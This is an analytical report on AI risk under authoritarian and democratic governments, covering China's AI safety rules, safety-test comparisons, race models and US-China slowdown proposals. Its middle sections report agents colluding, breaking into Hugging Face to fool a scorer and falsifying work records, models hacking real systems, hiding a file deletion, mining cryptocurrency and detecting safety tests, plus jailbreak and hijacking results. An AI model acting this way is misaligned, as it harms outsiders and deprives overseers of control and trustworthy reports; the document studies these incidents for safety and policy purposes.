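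Now suppose she could also go to a newspaper, a court or a member of parliament, and that this route worked 30% of the time whatever her superiors did. The ruler would miss the warning only if both routes failed, so the warning would get through 1 − (0.76 × 0.70) = 47% of the time. Authoritarian governments tend to close the public route by punishing people who use it. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false information after he had warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19.

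| How the warning travels | Chance that it reaches the ruler |
|---|---|
| Four layers, each 70% reliable | 24% |
| The same four layers, plus a public channel that works 30% of the time | 47% |
| Two layers, each 70% reliable | 49% |
| Four layers, each 90% reliable | 66% |

These probabilities are invented, but they suggest that a regime could solve much of the problem without a free press. Cutting the chain to two layers would help about as much as the public channel, and a ruler could do that by letting engineers report directly to his office. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a similar system that let hospitals report dangerous infections straight to Beijing. But when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, hospitals deferred to local health officials instead, because those officials still had power over them.

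Repeated warnings also help, but only if different people handle them. If five independent warnings each had a 24% chance of reaching the ruler, at least one would get through about 75% of the time. But if all five had to pass through the same frightened minister, the fifth would probably be no more likely to reach the ruler than the first.

Scholars disagree about how much information rulers lose through repression. In 1998, the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that repression makes autocrats less secure by hiding discontent from them. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) questions whether this dilemma exists. The debate concerns rulers' knowledge of what the public thinks of them. Warnings about AI would come from a much smaller group of engineers and officials, whom a ruler could question in person, though he would need to know what to ask.

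### Loyalty before competence

A ruler may also choose advisers who are bad at spotting danger. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, use a formal model to explain why a rational dictator would do this. In their model, the ruler does not know whether her position is vulnerable, and if it is, she loses power unless she takes precautions. She appoints an adviser to find out, but the adviser can betray her by reporting that all is well, in the hope of a reward from whoever replaces her.

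Competent advisers are more dangerous because they can better tell when a betrayal would succeed. If the ruler is vulnerable with probability *q* and the adviser reads the situation correctly with probability *θ*, then when the adviser sees signs of danger, the probability that the danger is real is *qθ* / (*qθ* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*)). Suppose *q* is 20%. An adviser who is right 90% of the time can be 69% sure that the ruler is vulnerable, which may make betrayal worth the risk. One who is right only 60% of the time can be 27% sure, so he is more likely to stay loyal. But he will also miss 40% of real dangers, compared with 10% for the better adviser.

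Repression worsens the trade-off between loyalty and competence in choosing advisers. A ruler who has had her opponents killed can expect to be killed if she loses power, so she puts more weight on loyalty and gets worse advice. Egorov and Sonin call the result an "informational bubble". They also find that more effective repression leads to less competent advisers, except where rulers have stopped repressing each other altogether. If AI makes repression more effective, it could therefore leave a ruler with worse advice on many subjects, including AI.

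Choosing officials for loyalty over competence may be an especially serious problem for AI safety. The people best able to judge whether a model is safe are also best able to hide a secret loyalty in it, so a ruler who fears betrayal has good reason to keep them at a distance. He might prefer a trusted official who cannot tell a thorough safety test from a superficial one.

Egorov and Sonin's main example is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Before the invasion, Vladimir Putin ignored military and foreign-policy experts unless they fully supported the war. They also cite Mao's Great Leap Forward, which led to mass famine. These cases illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for it, because they are well known for having ended badly. Democracies make such mistakes too. Egorov and Sonin mention the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which rested partly on greatly underestimating the costs.

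A ruler can reduce the problem by appointing several advisers. Each is then less tempted to betray the ruler, because another might tell the truth, and together they have more information. China's collective leadership once worked somewhat like this. Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese elite politics, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that members of the Politburo Standing Committee used to debate policy as formal equals and sometimes overruled the party's leader. Xi Jinping has since moved most decisions into smaller groups whose other members almost all rank below him, and Shih thinks they would never argue with him about policy. But Shih also said that experts talk to China's leaders all the time, and that Xi is probably better prepared than American leaders.

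### Winning over the people at the top

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI is much more likely to take power by gaining rulers' trust than through a robot rebellion, and that this could happen far more easily in an authoritarian regime. A system that gained influence over one leader and a few aides could affect a whole country's policy. In a democracy, it would also have to get past courts, a legislature, rival parties and perhaps the next election.

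An AI system could gain control over a leader's decisions without planning to seize power. According to Shih, Xi receives a briefing book before each meeting, with policy options to choose from. Suppose an AI system drafted those options, and its developers trained it on which ones the leader had approved. It might learn to present the options he would like and leave out the facts that would trouble him. If its advice seemed to work, officials would start to consult the system before proposing anything, and after a few years it might be impossible to tell which decisions were still the leader's own.

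Harari says that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. That trust would be hard to establish, since dictators who survive for long are usually suspicious. Shih expects the Chinese Communist Party to want a person to check everything an AI system produces, even if the system seems reliable. A suspicious ruler might still come to trust a machine more than his generals, because the machine has no family, faction or ambition that he can see.

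*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that the type of government makes little difference. As states build AI into surveillance, defence and other basic functions, it says, they will find it harder to stop using it and become less able to govern it, whether or not they hold elections. Such dependence is plausible in both democracies and authoritarian states. But a democracy has regular opportunities to correct misplaced trust, because a new government can abandon a system its predecessor relied on without admitting a mistake of its own.

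### Why a regime might be more careful

A government preoccupied with staying in power has good reason to fear a technology that could take power from it. Shih told Patel about a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who then oversaw science and technology. As Shih recalled it, Ding said that China should invest in AI but not go all out without knowing what the brakes were: "We have to develop the brakes at the same time." Shih explained that the party is very afraid that someone, abroad or within its own ranks, will use AI to usurp its authority.

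He expects the party to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the job of stopping the AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, already has staff who can shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team. A Western government that wanted to do the same might need a new law and could face years of litigation.

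When Patel asked what would make these people shut a system down, Shih gave the example of material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading too quickly for the censors to control. Forbidden content like this is easy to recognise. Staff watching for it could easily miss a misaligned system, which might produce nothing forbidden and seem unusually productive until it had access to something important.

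The two fears overlap in one respect. A regime worried about a rival hiding a secret loyalty in the regime's AI systems would want tools to detect hidden aims, and those tools might also reveal aims that nobody intended. Its paranoia could therefore lead it to fund useful alignment research.

An authoritarian government's power to halt projects could make up for its poor flow of information. In the illustration above, a warning was about twice as likely to get through with a public channel as without one (47% compared with 24%). An authoritarian government would therefore stop as many dangerous projects as an open one if it were about twice as likely to act on the warnings it received. That is conceivable, since a democratic government may hear a warning and have no legal power to act on it. But a ruler who has staked his prestige on a project may be less willing to stop it than a regulator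 who has not.

Competition gives domestic developers a reason to cut corners, and central control could end it. A government could merge its laboratories or decide which of them gets the chips. China has not done this. In June, the American think tank CNAS (2026) assessed systems from seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Shih described China's immediate reaction to DeepSeek's success as very enthusiastic, and Patel observed that the big technology companies had adopted its models as fast as they could. Rivalry with the United States also gives Chinese developers a reason to cut corners.

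### What China has done about loss of control

Chinese official documents discuss loss of control. In September 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

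China's binding AI rules mostly govern content. The national standard for public chatbots lists 31 risks, and a model escaping human control is not among them. A developer can therefore be punished for a model that insults a national hero, but has no detailed rule to follow for checking whether an agent would resist being switched off.

Testing is becoming more systematic. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited companies to register their models for assessment in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests ChinAI highlights mainly concern reliability and cybersecurity, and cover coding models, development platforms, AI smartphones and automated security tools for agents.

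*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes tests of whether models would copy themselves in escape scenarios. It also studies "mis-evolution", in which an agent's behaviour gets worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. So China has researchers who understand the problem and work on it in public. It is less clear whether they could delay the release of a model that a large company, or the army, wanted to use.

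### How safety practice compares

Chinese developers publish much less about safety than the leading American ones. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and uses the figures to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Antipov (2026) says in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian news report on Chinese AI, that only 9 of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. Many of those releases were probably minor updates, which rarely get their own assessment in any country.

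A developer that publishes nothing may still test its models privately. Some of the gap in published testing may exist because a company in China that announced a dangerous flaw in its own product would invite regulators' attention. But outsiders cannot point out what was missed in tests they cannot see.

Outside testing gives more direct evidence. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. In a simulation, agents hijacked this way sent phishing emails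 and stole passwords.

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary announced the results by saying "American AI dominates", so it had some interest in the outcome. However, CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more favourable results for a Chinese model, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, but when CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, these succeeded sooner than they did against closed American models.

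GLM-5.2 did worse in other areas. It answered sensitive biological questions at a much higher rate than the American models, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on real software. The test conditions differed somewhat, however, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers but tested the American models as the public gets them, with any extra filters their developers had added.

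The ratio of 94% to 8% therefore no longer describes Chinese AI in general. CNAS was still citing the twelvefold difference in hijacking in June 2026, but GLM-5.2's results a month later suggest that a Chinese developer can close much of this gap when it tries. They also suggest that the gap had more to do with DeepSeek's priorities than with China's form of government.

### Misuse and misalignment

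Most of these tests measure resistance to misuse, meaning whether a model will refuse to help a user do something harmful. Alignment concerns what the model itself is trying to do. A model that refused every request for a weapon might still deceive the ministry that ran it, and one that helped anyone with anything might have no aims of its own.

An authoritarian state might prefer a model that refuses less, since its security services would want help with hacking and its army would want help with weapons. Low refusal rates are dangerous for other people, especially when the model's weights are public, but they do not mean that the state will lose control of the model. Hijacking is more relevant to control, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to turn a ministry's AI agents against the ministry, though the agents would then be serving that service's aims rather than their own.

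There is much less comparative evidence on alignment, and it is becoming harder to collect because models can detect when they are being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports on a June 2026 study of how often models recognised an alignment test and adjusted their answers. The rate was nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low rate to weaker reasoning. Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

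As this ability spreads, a good test result becomes weaker evidence that a system is safe to deploy. This is a problem for every government, but it would be worse for one whose officials treated a certificate as proof of safety and had no critics to tell them otherwise.

Tests of cheating suggest that differences between developers matter a great deal. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. It gives each model 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%,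 and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

These three models come from companies in the same country, and two come from the same company, so the type of government cannot explain a range that wide. A government could still affect the average, for example by requiring tests or punishing developers that skip them, but how a company trains each model seems to matter much more.

### Misaligned conduct in American laboratories

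In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on hacking exercises when hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had managed to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

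Many of the agents had unsolvable exercises. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work, so they also looked for ways to falsify those records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsifications. An AI system that falsifies its records adds another unreliable link to the chain of reporting, below the engineer who is supposed to raise the alarm.

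Anthropic found four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, and analysed them in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic concluded that the model had pursued its task recklessly and had misread strong evidence that its surroundings were real, in a way that favoured carrying on.

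Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

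These cases are limited evidence because the models were working on hacking exercises without the safeguards that apply to public products, and they were trying to complete their tasks, not to gain lasting power. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, but it knew of none that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

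Even so, a democratic government and a free press did not stop American companies from running misaligned agents that harmed outsiders. The incidents do not show that American models are worse aligned than Chinese ones. American companies have the most capable models and test them on a very large scale, so they have more opportunities for such accidents, and they may also be more likely to disclose them.

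### What would have become public under censorship?

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, a week after the worst of the attack, and said so publicly the next day.

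That admission seems to have led to others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days later, referred to OpenAI's disclosure and urged other laboratories to search their own records. Anthropic found the fourth case in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that its models were misaligned and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs.

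The public record is still incomplete. METR could not choose which dates it investigated, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it disclosed any important omissions. Forlini points out that OpenAI never published the instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Outsiders might therefore never have heard of its behaviour without the break-in.

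Under censorship, whether the attack became public would have depended largely on who the victim was. A foreign company like Hugging Face would have announced it anyway. A domestic one might have needed permission, and officials could have told it to report privately. The government might then have known as much as the American public did, or more, because it could have demanded the full records. Other developers would have had less chance to learn from the mistake, and nobody outside could have challenged a first explanation that was too favorable to the company.

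News of foreign failures does reach China. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published figures on cheating by five American models in its hacking tests. It described the figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. Within days, 茄子 (2026) reported them on a Chinese news portal in *最新安全评估報告*. They ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Chinese developers can therefore learn from American mistakes, though less news of Chinese mistakes reaches American developers.

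Some AI failures in authoritarian states become public. Researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an agent they were training had, without instructions, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Researchers in China can still publish such findings, at least when the failure doesn't embarrass anyone powerful. The public would be less likely to learn of an accident inside a ministry or the army, although democracies also keep military accidents secret.

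A lack of reports from an authoritarian state is weak evidence that its AI systems are well behaved. If four serious incidents had occurred there, and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 66% chance that none became public. If each had a 50% chance, the chance that none became public would be 6%.

Publicity also comes too late to prevent the first accident. It helped American companies correct their monitoring after agents had broken into other people's systems, but they could do so only because the damage was limited. If the first serious failure of a much more capable system were irreversible, a free press could do little about it. To prevent such a failure, someone would have to find the problem before deployment and have the power to stop the system from being deployed.

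## Does a close race between states lead to less careful deployment?

A close race probably makes developers less careful, because a team that is only slightly behind can win by cutting its safety work. It is much less clear that a large lead would make the leader careful. The governments and companies now ahead have shown little wish to slow down on their own.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

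Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is large, the gaps in skill between teams are usually bigger than any advantage a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

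The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the table, *k* stands for *en* − *e* + 1, and safety is at most 1.

| Whose capability the teams know | Safety level of the winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, not even their own | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* ≥ *en* |
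| Only their own | *x*/*k*, where *x* is the winner's capability | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if *µ* < *k*; *k*^*n*/((*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) if *µ* ≥ *k* |
| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is the winner's lead in capability over the runner-up | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* < *e*; the same plus (*µ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) if *µ* ≥ *e* |

In the simplest case, two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1. Suppose both choose safety *s*, and one considers cutting its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*, and winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by *sε*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by *ε*, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The cut therefore benefits the team whenever *s* is above 0.5. Both teams end up at *s* = 0.5,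 and half of all races end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety, so both would gain from a binding agreement.

### More teams and more information

The next table applies the formulas to teams with the greatest enmity the model allows (*e* = 1).

| Importance of skill (*µ*) | Teams | Disaster if teams know nobody's capability | Disaster if they know only their own | Disaster if they know everyone's |
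|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two (a 0.5% chance of disaster compared with 1.3%). Only weak teams take big risks then, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with five teams. When everyone's capability is known, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and having more teams makes a close runner-up more likely.

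Information is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With two teams and *µ* = 1, halving enmity (*e*) would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to zero if the teams knew no one's capability, from 67% to 56% if they knew only their own, and from 67% to 42% if they knew everyone's.

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, although some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. It treats building a system and deploying it as a single step, whereas a real developer could finish a system and then hold it back for testing.

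### Would a longer American lead be safer?

In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening export controls on chips and stopping Chinese developers from distilling American models. Anthropic expects that if Chinese laboratories were level or just behind, companies in both countries would release models faster and with less testing, and governments would avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind. It also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

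The model gives this argument some support. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers knew almost nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now release models and publish test scores, so the case where everyone's capability is known probably fits better. In that case, the leader's safety level is *Δ*/*e*, which rises with its lead.

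Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is not convinced that a close race leads to less careful deployment. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he quotes the model's finding that extra teams can reduce the danger at high capability. This gives his view little support, because the finding concerns the number of teams rather than the size of the lead, and it holds only when teams know nothing about their rivals.

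Ding's other objection, that tighter chip controls will damage cooperation with China, is stronger. He argues that this would be especially harmful if governments later wanted to verify an agreement with monitoring devices on the chips. In the model, worse relations mean higher enmity, *e*. If a policy doubled the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4. Ding accepts that the controls might still be worthwhile.

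Beliefs about the other side's government affect enmity too. An American who thinks a Chinese victory would mean permanent tyranny has a high *e*, and so does a Chinese leader who thinks an American victory would bring down the party. Warnings about authoritarian AI could therefore make the race more dangerous even if they are accurate.

A national lead would also leave American companies racing each other. The *Δ* in the formula is the gap to the next team, whichever country that team is in. If two American companies were a month apart, a two-year lead over China would not by itself make either more careful. The lead would mainly let the American government regulate both companies without worrying that China would overtake them, so its value for safety would depend heavily on whether the government regulated them.

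It is also not obvious how a developer could use up its lead safely. The model's race ends when somebody builds the first powerful AI, but Anthropic describes the competition with China as a contest with no finish line. If a developer with a 12-month lead spent three months longer than its rival testing each generation of models, its lead would be gone after four generations, unless its larger supply of chips let it pull ahead again in between.

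Even 24 months may be too short to solve alignment. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI development, says that human researchers working alone probably could not solve it in a decade. He thinks a huge workforce of trustworthy AI researchers might do it in a few years, but somebody would first have to make those AIs trustworthy.

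### If China took the lead

Any Chinese lead would probably be narrow. China has much less compute than the United States, and Kokotajlo says that its progress largely builds on American progress. Chinese laboratories would also lose one of their main shortcuts, distillation, once they took the lead, because they would have no stronger model to learn from.

In the model, that would be dangerous for everyone. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner's safety level is only 0.1. An American lead of the same size would be just as dangerous, since the formula doesn't depend on who is ahead. But a narrow lead would make it harder for the Chinese government to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

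The argument is weaker if a small lead can grow. A laboratory whose AI did most of its research might turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. Anthropic expects such growth to favour whoever has the most compute, which would put China at a disadvantage unless it had found a much more efficient method or obtained far more chips.

### Do leaders spend their lead on caution?

In the model, the leader uses its whole advantage for safety because the model includes no other use for it. A real government might prefer to use its advantage for military power, and a company for market share.

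Donald Trump's position in September 2026 is evidence that a close race leads to less careful deployment. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. The United States was already ahead, yet he treated caution as a threat to its lead. Supporters of a longer lead could reply that this one was too short for him to feel safe, but they would need to explain how long a lead would be enough.

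Anthropic's own conduct also fits what the model predicts for a team with close rivals. In February 2026, three months before it published its case for an American lead, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A leading developer with an unusual public emphasis on safety was therefore unwilling to promise that it would stop while others carried on. We can't infer from this what Anthropic would do with a two-year lead, because it has never had one over its American competitors. It might still pause if the others had to pause too.

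China has passed up an opportunity to go faster. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States had eased its export controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200. But the licensed chips were still not moving in September, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

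Chinese companies seem to want American chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge". The low orders may therefore reflect pressure from Beijing, but the terms of the American licences could also have put buyers off, and Bessent is not a neutral source.

If Beijing did discourage the purchases, it was willing to accept slower progress now in return for independence from American suppliers. That is some evidence against the idea that China will put speed in AI above everything else. But it is not evidence that Beijing is cautious about AI, and a China with its own chip industry would be harder to slow down later. Such a choice would also fit Ding's view of the competition as a marathon. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies, so export controls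 that push China to make its own chips could backfire in the long run. That history may be a poor guide if AI greatly speeds up its own development, a possibility Ding discusses only briefly.

### A verified slowdown

The AI Futures Project proposes that the two countries slow down together. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and released in July 2026, is a detailed scenario that its authors offer as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote small parts of the plan, describes the main steps:

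1. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The plan's authors estimate that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move those chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can audit what the other is doing.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable new models may be and raise it in both countries at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training and selling models below the ceiling.
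5. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts and use millions of these systems, inside heavily guarded data centres, to work on alignment. If the problem remains unsolved, the pause can continue.

The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

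Plan A also has to prevent the slowdown from leading to a faster race later. If the deal collapsed after several years, both sides might have 10 or 100 times as much compute as when they signed it. The plan therefore makes new data centres easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

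Plan A would require developers to publish how they train their models. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous when teams are free to set their own safety level. Under Plan A, however, a laboratory that discovered a rival close behind could not respond by dropping its precautions unless it could evade the inspectors. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest agreements that move teams away from the Nash equilibrium, and warn that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach.

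### Why the deal could fail

China and the United States could each hide some chips. Plan A calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, but *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges internal disagreement about this and substantial remaining uncertainty. Better chips and algorithms would also let ever smaller facilities train dangerous models, until inspectors could no longer find all the facilities.

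Treaties can also collapse. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, as Astral Codex Ten points out. Plan A therefore aims to finish the most important work within a decade or two. It gives a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt something like it, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

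The two governments would also have to agree on who gains. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably find unacceptable. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan explains how to make compute visible to both governments but has no procedures for making decisions. The governments might disagree, for example, about whether a new model was safe enough to justify raising the ceiling.

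Plan A would reduce the danger of a race by bringing an authoritarian state to the AI frontier. Astral Codex Ten expects that each country might eventually give its AI systems its own values, and that aligned AI would take control of nuclear weapons so that nobody could seize them in a coup. In China, such a system might also protect the ruler from plots by insiders. A safer transition could therefore make an authoritarian regime more durable.

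Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, because they learn so much from American models. If he is right, a country has room to be more cautious than the race model suggests, because in that model each team's capability is independent of the others'. That room would shrink as Chinese laboratories learned to make progress on their own.

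### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks have produced much less than Plan A would need. In 2024, the United States and China agreed that a human would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing. In September they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, which both governments publicly confirmed, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

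Neither government has said what would count as a serious incident. By mid-November it was also unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel will be of little use if officials hide an accident from their own leaders, or if the leaders decide the accident is too embarrassing to report.

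Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI and that no major operation should start without a human involved. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work.

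None of these agreements provides for inspections, chip counts or a cap on AI capability. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China would see any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts partly because it has never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first hotline and test-ban agreements nine months after that crisis.

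Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent maintained that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

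## How is AI capability divided between states, and how would authoritarian access change that?

In late 2026, the best Chinese models are probably several months behind the best American ones, but the United States has roughly ten times as much compute. China is therefore much closer to the United States in what its models can do than in how many copies it can run. If China closed both gaps, it would be harder for any one state to dominate the others, but more governments could use advanced AI to entrench themselves at home.

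### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between US and Chinese models looks very small on benchmarks, the standard tasks researchers use to compare models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, says the gap reached about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. However, percentages from different rankings are not comparable. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March, when Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was still in double digits.

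The gap looks larger when it is measured in months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to a six-month-old American model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

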